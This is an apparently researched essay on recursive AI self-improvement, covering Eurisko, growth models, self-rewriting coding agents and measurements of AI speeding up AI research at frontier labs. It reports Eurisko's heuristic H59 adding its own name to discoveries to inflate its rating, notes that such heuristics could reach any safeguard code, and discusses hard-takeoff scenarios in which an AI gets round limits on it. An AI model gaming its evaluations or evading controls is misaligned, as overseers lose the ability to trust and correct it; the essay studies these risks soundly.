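Mathematical proofs are much harder to fake. A fairly small program can check a proof written in the language Lean one step at a time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic analogue of the claim that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, which Mahoney complained nobody had proved.

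These proofs answer his question about how people could test for an ability greater than their own. Generations of experts had failed to find them, yet a program with no mathematical talent can check them. The checker doesn't have to become more intelligent as the prover does, so a seed AI could keep using the same checker however capable it became.

Mahoney could reply that solving one such problem shows only a slight advantage over the people who failed. But the advantage no longer looks slight, since djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

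Proving a theorem isn't self-improvement, though, and a model doesn't become any better at mathematics by finding a proof unless somebody trains it on the result. People also have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. The three cases compare with Mahoney's conditions as follows:

| Mahoney's condition | AlphaGo Zero | Absolute Zero | The 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
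| No outside information about how to improve | Met, apart from the rules and the learning method | Broken: the model had already learned from human writing | Broken for the same reason |
| The program alone judges its successors | Broken: people chose the game and the pass mark | Broken: the model chose the tasks, but people chose the checker | Does not apply: the checker judged proofs, not successors |
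| Improvement does not rely on random changes and selection | Met | Met | Does not apply |
| The test still works above the human level | Met for Go | Possible, but not shown | Met for mathematics |

None of them gives the program sole authority over its successors, but that may matter less than Mahoney thought. People write the first version of a seed AI, so they could include a checker in it, and Mahoney's later rule allowed a program to use information available at the start. The people who chose AlphaGo Zero's pass mark, for example, didn't have to judge any of its games. The main difficulty arises when the checker measures something slightly different from what its makers want, because the program then can't tell that it should use a different checker.

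### Goals with no cheap check

Besides proving theorems and writing code that passes tests, researchers improving AI have to decide which questions are worth studying, which surprising results to believe and when to give up on an idea. Mahoney's argument is strongest for these decisions, because it may take months to find out whether a decision was right, and a good one can still turn out badly.

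Four hundred games would take about 20 seconds at the rate AlphaGo Zero played its training games. Suppose instead that a program must test whether its successor is better at choosing experiments, and that each comparison requires a month-long experiment. Four hundred comparisons would take 33 years in sequence. Running them all at once would be quicker but would require 400 times as many machines. Shorter experiments cost less, and TasteVal, a 2026 test of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses tasks with measurable results. But a program that relied on short experiments might come to favour ideas that produce results quickly, just as the program with the time limit dropped its slow solutions.

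A good general test of intelligence would help, since the program could use it instead of testing each kind of judgement separately. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* describes one based on how well a system finds short programs that reproduce and predict data. It resembles Mahoney's Wikipedia test, and has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But a program that did better on it might not be better at research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability outside it. Mitropolsky (2026) still lists two of Mahoney's problems among those without a good answer: how to tell which of two AI models is more intelligent, and whether models can make themselves more intelligent without outside help.

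For now, people supply much of the judgement that AI systems lack. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that human engineers still organise, direct and evaluate the work of coding agents. A seed AI could rely on people in the same way, but its research judgement would then improve only as fast as people could assess it.

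## Whether self-improvement continues or runs out

A program that can recognise an improvement may still run out of improvements. Eurisko, Yudkowsky's best example in 1999 of a seed AI, ran out, and both he and the sceptics used it as evidence.

### AM and Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover mathematical ideas. AM started with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try, and some elementary concepts about sets. It stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, one piece of code checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. AM changed "set" to "list" and got a test for lists of lists, which was also a meaningful concept.

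Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed AM's failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, added that AM's early success had been something of a fluke. Lisp can express many mathematical ideas very briefly, so a small change to the code often produced another sensible idea. As AM built on its own concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes to code that long produce nonsense.

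Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, a program that could discover heuristics as well as concepts. The early results were terrible, because many heuristics contained over a page of code. Over six years he divided the heuristics into small, labelled parts, such as the conditions for using a heuristic and the actions to take. The average part shrank from 60 lines to three, and changing the parts began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so a heuristic could work on another heuristic or on itself.

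Lenat describes what happened to one of them, H12:

1. H12 had often succeeded, so a heuristic that recommended generalising successful operations proposed making a more general version of it.
2. Another heuristic found that H12's quick test of whether it might be relevant joined its conditions with "and", and changed this to "or".
3. The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
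4. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and followed each of them some of the time to see how it did. It kept two. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

This is strong self-improvement on a very small scale, since Eurisko became slightly better at changing its own heuristics.

### What Eurisko achieved

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Nobody connected with the program had ever played it. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and drew new heuristics from the results. Most of its human opponents entered about 20 large ships with huge guns, while Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and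 its opponent lost five, so the opponent ran out first. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

These wins are weaker evidence of self-improvement than they may seem. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. He admitted that the program had mostly found loopholes. For instance, the first hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed only 99.

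It did less well at mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

Letting the program alter itself also caused problems. One heuristic, H59, quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat discovered that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he put a small part of the code off limits. Eurisko could also modify the code that controlled its main loop, but this always caused bugs. Lenat blamed its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

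### Why it stopped

In 1983 Lenat still thought Eurisko could avoid AM's fate by inventing new kinds of labelled part as it went along, about one for every seven heuristics, to keep its descriptions short. But he soon left it for Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He had come to believe that programs learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows very little soon runs out of things it can learn. If he was right, Eurisko could not have gained the knowledge it needed by rewriting its heuristics.

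In *recursion magic*, Yudkowsky argued that Lenat's program Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities and go straight to the promising ones. It changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others to keep the process going. This did not surprise him, because the program had started so far below human intelligence. One commenter replied that all insights "bottom out" as Eurisko's had, and that ever-increasing gains from applying some rule are a fantasy.

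Eurisko's failure can't settle this disagreement, because both sides would expect such a simple program to stop improving itself. It was also a less complete test than Yudkowsky suggested when he called it "a cycle more closed than anything that had ever existed". Lenat was removing unwanted heuristics every morning, and Eurisko never managed to improve its own control code.

The results themselves were also in some doubt. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) criticized Lenat for never releasing the source code and noted that nobody had reproduced his findings. Yudkowsky was glad the code was unavailable. He feared that if people kept making such programs a little more capable, one would eventually take off, and he didn't know how many steps that would require.

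### A doctor and a patient

In 1999 members of the Extropians list discussed a simpler program, which Mike Perry had written for his 1984 PhD. It ran as two copies, which one member described as a doctor and a patient. The doctor changed the patient and tested it on problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Once the patient had improved, a copy of it replaced the doctor. Perry hoped the better doctor would find more improvements, and that this would continue until the program was far more intelligent than people.

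The new doctor found a few more improvements, but after two or three rounds the process stopped. It had reached a local maximum, where none of the changes the doctor could make would help.

The list member suggested as a second explanation that a program may become harder to improve as it gets better. He proposed dividing the increase in its intelligence by the increase in its complexity. If a round of changes makes a program 50% more intelligent but only 25% more complicated, the next round should be easier. If it makes the program 10% more intelligent but 20% more complicated, the next round should be harder. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence or complexity precisely, but the idea fits AM well because AM's discoveries made its concepts too long to alter usefully.

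### Adding up the gains

Suppose a program gains 10 points of ability in its first round of self-improvement, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds it has gained:

10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If r is below 1, the total cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − r), however many rounds there are. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Rounds | Total gain if r = 0.9 | Total gain if r = 1 | Total gain if r = 1.1 |
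|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 87.8 | 200 | 573 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 500 | 11,639 |

With r at 0.9, the program approaches 100 points but never reaches it, while with r at 1.1 it passes 100 in the eighth round and keeps accelerating. After three rounds the two programs are only six points apart, so with imprecise tests it would be easy to mistake one for the other. In a real system r would probably change. It might start at 1.1 and drop below 1 once the easy improvements were gone.

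Gains can also keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. If the first round gains 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, the total will eventually pass any number, but it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, a post to SL4, describes a similar case in which a program improves more slowly as it becomes more capable. Under his equation the program never stops improving, but each doubling of its capability takes four times as long as the last. Such a program neither stalls nor runs away, which were the outcomes Yudkowsky expected, though in practice it would soon look as if it had stalled.

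### Slow and fast chain reactions

Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile uses a number, *k*, that has much the same role as r. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses *k* to compare opinions about self-improving AI. People who expect a "fizzle" think *k* is well below 1, perhaps because each small gain in ability requires a huge increase in computing. Those who expect "combustion" think it is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, where people have long reinvested their gains without growth exploding. An "explosion" requires *k* to be well above 1 and the rounds of improvement to be short.

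The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because each round took so long. Most of the neutrons from a splitting atom come out at once, but about 0.6% come out later, as the fragments break down. Fermi's pile needed these delayed neutrons to keep going, since without them *k* would have been only 0.9946. With them it was 1.0006, so the reaction doubled in about 1,155 rounds. The delayed neutrons lengthened the average round to about a tenth of a second, so each doubling took two minutes. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

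An AI might similarly have *k* above 1 only because it can pay for new chip factories, which take years to build. Yudkowsky's explosion requires improvements that the AI can use almost immediately, such as better software or access to more of the computers that already exist. He also noted that an AI, unlike a pile with its control rods in, might find ways around whatever was holding it back.

### Faster than exponential

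In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that adding recursion can mean replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). The first equation makes ability depend on elapsed time, while the second makes the speed of improvement depend on the ability reached so far. Steady growth then becomes exponential, and exponential growth becomes much faster, reaching infinity in a finite time. A commenter pointed out in reply that it is an open question which AIs would behave this way.

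Economists often use a more flexible equation:

dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

Here A is ability, c is a constant and p determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. If p is 1, growth is exponential and A doubles every 6.9 years. If p is 2, the first three doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. A reaches 10 after nine years, compared with about 2.5 when p is 1, and becomes infinite after ten years.

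Nobody expects a real AI to become infinitely capable, but the equation could still be useful if an AI followed the curve for a while before something slowed it down. In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) found that such growth is harder to achieve than the equation implies. Some curves rise faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Also, in the equation each tiny gain immediately starts producing further gains, whereas real self-improvement happens in rounds because designing, building and testing a successor takes time.

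This leads to Ord's main result, that an AI can reach infinite ability by a given date only if its rounds of self-improvement shrink towards zero, quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite time. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI would have to complete infinitely many of them before that date. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into two years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would take forever. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gains in each round don't need to grow, as long as their total has no limit.

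For example, Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AIs had taken over making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But some steps, such as building equipment or training a model, have a minimum length. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five would take just under four years, and computing speed would then double every month, increasing about 4,000-fold a year.

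That is only exponential growth, but it is still extremely fast. Ord's result therefore makes a literal singularity very unlikely but does not rule out a hard takeoff. It is also a reason to track how long each round takes, how short rounds could become, and how much AI systems improve in each one.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Eurisko did not really understand the code it was changing. A language model can read a program, work out why it failed and suggest a sensible change, so programs that use one to rewrite themselves are a better test of Yudkowsky's explanation. These programs usually keep the language model fixed and rewrite their scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and tools and checks its work.

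An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023. It started as a short program that prompted a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code and kept the best. The researchers then ran it on its own code. Over several rounds, the program got better at improving other code when it used GPT-4, but got worse when it used the weaker GPT-3.5.

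The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a single coding agent, which, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, an agent rewrites its own code and the system tests the new version on programming problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system keeps a growing archive of varied agents and can develop any of them further. If one line of agents can't improve any more, the system can escape the kind of trap that stopped Perry's program by going back to an older agent and trying a different change.

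The later Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This measure is closer to what matters for self-improvement, because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may not be good at producing better agents.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the strongest results of 2026. Most earlier systems showed an agent one of its failures and asked it to fix the cause. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent several of its attempts at different problems, so it can look for a weakness they share. Or it can show the agent how another agent, from a different branch of the archive, tackled the same problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on a set of 60 real software bugs, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, though the two used different models.

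Starting and final scores for the main systems are:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | The program that improves other programs | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | Small algorithmic problems | Rose with GPT-4, fell with GPT-3.5 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | All of its own code outside the model | The language model | Real software bugs (part of SWE-bench Verified) | 17% to 53% |
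| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rules for running the archive | Real software bugs (part of SWE-bench) | 20% to 50% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | The agent's code | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the rules for running the archive | Programming exercises in several languages (Polyglot) | 50.8% to 93.3% |

These are large gains, but they don't show that the systems' ability to improve themselves grew as much. A system that chooses agents by their test scores may also pick some that do well only on that test. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that guards against this by keeping a change only if it also holds up on separate benchmarks.

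Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their gains were more general. They moved the scaffold their system had developed with the Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot. DeepSeek had no part in designing the scaffold, so the scaffold evidently doesn't depend on Qwen's quirks. The score alone is not enough to determine how much the scaffold helped, though, because a more capable model might do well with a simpler scaffold.

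### Whether the fixed model is the limit

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare a system that can improve its scaffold but not its model to a craftsman who can improve his workshop but not his hands. Better tools let him make things he couldn't make before, but his skill still limits what he can do with them. If a fixed model similarly limits what any scaffold can achieve, the gains from improving the scaffold must eventually shrink towards zero.

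One of Hines's models from 2009 shows how the gains from self-improvement could run out. Suppose each step of a program's work passes through a part it can rewrite and a part it can't, and each part takes a tenth of a second. The program completes five steps a second. If it makes the first part ten times faster, it completes about nine. At a hundred times faster, it completes 9.9, and no further improvement to that part can bring it to ten.

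But the limit may be much higher than the starting score suggests. The Qwen model solved about half of the Polyglot problems with its original scaffold and nearly all of them with the new one. Someone who had tested only the original scaffold might have concluded that the model couldn't solve the rest. A scaffold can also include any other software, perhaps even a program that trains a new model. The idea that a fixed model limits every possible scaffold is therefore an assumption, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge.

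In one experiment, coding agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs, and the improvement from each extra round shrank towards zero. But the remaining bugs were fewer and harder, and the agents were revising their answers, not their scaffolds. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved version to the next. The same thing happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so a fixed language model can't be the only explanation for the decline.

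The experiment also has some bearing on Hall's idea of a community of AIs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents that used models from one family and found that most failed on the same 23 of the 55 bugs. A majority vote would therefore have failed on those bugs. Choosing the best agent's answer would avoid some of these failures, but it can't solve a bug that every agent fails on, and there was at least one such bug. This supports the worry that copies of one AI would share blind spots.

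Some evidence suggests that how well self-improvement works depends on the model. The Self-Taught Optimizer worked with GPT-4 and failed with GPT-3.5. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite work by Xue and Yang in which a language model designed its own improvement process. This process beat more structured methods when the model was strong but lost to them when the model was only moderately capable. These comparisons suggest that a better model can make better use of freedom to change its scaffold, but they don't show that the model is what eventually stops the gains.

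Other limits could produce the same pattern. The easiest improvements may come first, and a test score can't rise above 100%. The Mendel Gödel Machine could gain at most another 6.7 points on Polyglot, however fast it was improving. Eurisko also stopped improving, though it had no fixed language model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, but they haven't run it. It would keep the model the same, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain from each round and the range of problems the agent can solve.

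So the gains probably level off, and the fixed model is a likely but unproven reason. Ord also thinks an agent that only redesigns its scaffold is very unlikely to take off. Each round of redesign can take as little as a few seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects the agent to run out of useful changes quickly.

### Improving the model as well

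AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has slightly sped up the training of the language models it runs on. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it as a combination of code written by language models, automatic evaluation and evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve runs on versions of Google's Gemini, and it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

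In this case a program helped to train the kind of model it runs on, so the gains could in principle feed back into the program, but the feedback was very weak. If each new Gemini took 1% less time to train than the one before, the eleventh would take about 90% as long as the first. By Ord's reasoning, infinitely many such rounds would take 100 times as long as the first one, which is 25 years if the first takes three months. This assumes that every round saves another 1%, but there is a limit to how efficient matrix multiplication can get.

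Faster training is also only one way to improve a model. Google could use the time saved to train a better model, which might help AlphaEvolve find bigger savings. But estimating r requires the gains from two successive rounds, so a single 1% saving isn't enough to tell whether the process would continue or run out.

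## How capable a system must be before it can improve AI

AlphaEvolve made Gemini faster to train by rewriting a piece of ordinary code, even though most of what Gemini had learned was stored in numbers that neither AlphaEvolve nor anyone at Google could fully interpret. Participants in the 2008 debate disagreed about how intelligent an AI had to be to improve itself, but most assumed it would be able to understand how it worked. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own source code, and Loosemore and Goertzel made an AI's understanding of its own design their one absolute condition.

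### Networks in place of readable code

Eurisko is an example of what they had in mind. When it learned not to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, it stored the lesson in one place, as a rule that Lenat could read or delete. A language model contains no such rule. Its developers write a program that feeds a network huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the network predicts the text slightly better. Any programmer can read that program, but the finished numbers are much harder to interpret, because a single skill usually depends on a great many of them and each number affects many skills. Someone who wanted the model to plan experiments better would have no idea which numbers to change, and the model itself could do little better.

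Today's systems therefore improve AI much as people do. They write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, and eventually the company trains a new model. None of this requires a system to understand itself. Human researchers can't fully explain the networks they train either, but they have improved them greatly by finding which changes to training help. So Loosemore and Goertzel's condition was too strict, though their picture of an AI starting work at a research laboratory was fairly accurate.

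Without that condition, an AI can start helping sooner, but each round takes longer because it includes a training run. Changes that work on a small model also may not work on a large one. The self-rewriting prototypes avoid the training delay only by leaving the network unchanged.

### Whether building a successor counts

A model that helps train its successor doesn't change its own parameters, so one objection is that this isn't self-improvement. But the successor then takes over the work, so the next round starts with a better helper. Good's argument needed only machines that design better machines, so it doesn't matter much whether the gains build up in one program or across a series of them.

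It is harder to say whether a loop with people in it counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds, "We are not there yet". Forethought's broader usage would include Anthropic's present work, since it covers loops in which people do almost everything. A law about self-improving AI would have to choose a definition, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises as an open question for regulators.

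Yudkowsky divides a process into an improver and the material it works on. The improver is now a whole company, with its staff, models and computers. Each new model makes part of the improver better, so the company as a whole is strongly self-improving to some extent. It would probably return to the slower pace of a few years ago if it lost its models, but would probably soon stop making progress if it lost its researchers. The AI would be a seed AI only if it could continue to make progress without the researchers.

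### Writing the code

How close AI is to that depends on the part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) follows Epoch AI in dividing AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI now writes most of the code.

According to Anthropic, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's shared codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

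Critics answer that more code doesn't mean more research progress. Anthropic largely agrees, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, tried to work out what the figure implied about the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, and a reader's comment on his post shows why this is difficult. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in the same proportion. If coding took no time, she could finish twice as many projects, so she would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means she also does the other work faster, or now writes more code for each useful result. Another commenter had seen something like the latter on his team, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

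Staff surveys don't settle the question. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with its best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

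A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is more informative. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so the result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain in real training. But every model started from the same code, and the improvement between models is very large.

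As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

### Finishing a task without help

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the increase may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

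The averages hide big differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Both tasks are technical, so the agents' weakness isn't limited to work that depends on taste.

The success rates on longer tasks support the same conclusion. Agents finish 35% of them. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish only 21%. Their failures therefore seem to be concentrated in certain kinds of work, though researchers may also be choosing longer tasks more carefully. In either case, people can get a lot out of agents by learning which tasks to give them.

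OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months, and that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the second figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday to the total.

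METR instead measures ability on set tasks, using the time horizon introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours, and it still fails half of the tasks of that length.

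The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is only about four months of progress at METR's doubling time.

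Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain away the recent gains, which are on much longer tasks.

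### Choosing the next experiment

An excellent programmer may still waste months on badly chosen experiments. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 in which AI agents designed every experiment themselves. They had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model performed only as well as the weaker one, and 100% meant that it performed as well as it did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using $18,000 of computing.

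The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and the two researchers for perhaps 80, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were more efficient. Their method also did not work as well on full-scale models. And people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, which is often a large part of the work. Still, Anthropic could run those 800 hours in parallel, which it could not do with two people.

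Another Anthropic test examined decisions made partway through a project. The company found 129 moments in real work when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

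In those moments, the researcher was known to have made a mistake. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were an even mix of the two, always following the model would improve on her own choice only about 40% of the time. The model would be much more useful to someone who could tell when to follow its suggestions, but that also requires judgement.

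### Choosing the question

AI is weakest at deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR included some tasks of this kind in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks. Designing a test requires a sense of what other researchers need to know, and no program can check the answer.

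At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote between January and August. This share may understate their role in planning, because plans are short and one page of advice could direct a month of coding. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand or stop a project. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

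But this may be changing. In the November interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's staff complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

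Anthropic has tried to measure the whole range of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads" the work, meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

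By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude rated its own role and might have been too generous, which would make the lack of fully autonomous work more striking.

### How much faster AI is improving

Shares of code and tasks measure how much work AI does, but self-improvement depends on whether that work makes the next model better or gets it built sooner. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the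 current acceleration to AI.

This is the best available evidence that improvements in AI have begun to speed up further improvements, but it has serious gaps. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Nobody could run a controlled experiment in which Anthropic worked without AI. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

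If the pace has doubled, AI must be multiplying the researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has two steps, which are easiest to follow with round numbers:

1. Suppose better software and more computing power each used to double AI's overall capability once a year, making two doublings. To reach four doublings while computing power grows as before, software has to supply three doublings instead of one.
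2. Software progress takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then with a fixed supply of computing, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it requires nine times as much labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their gain at about twelve times, which is consistent with her figure, but METR criticised such estimates in May and they are no more reliable now.

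The same calculation shows how experiments limit the effect of even a very capable AI. With a hundred times as much labour, software would improve ten times as fast, doubling ten times a year, and computing power would add one more doubling. The total would be 11 doublings a year instead of two, or five and a half times the original pace, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. An AI could do better by learning more from each experiment, and Claude's improvement at choosing the next step is an early sign that this may be possible. AI could also help produce more chips, but that takes longer.

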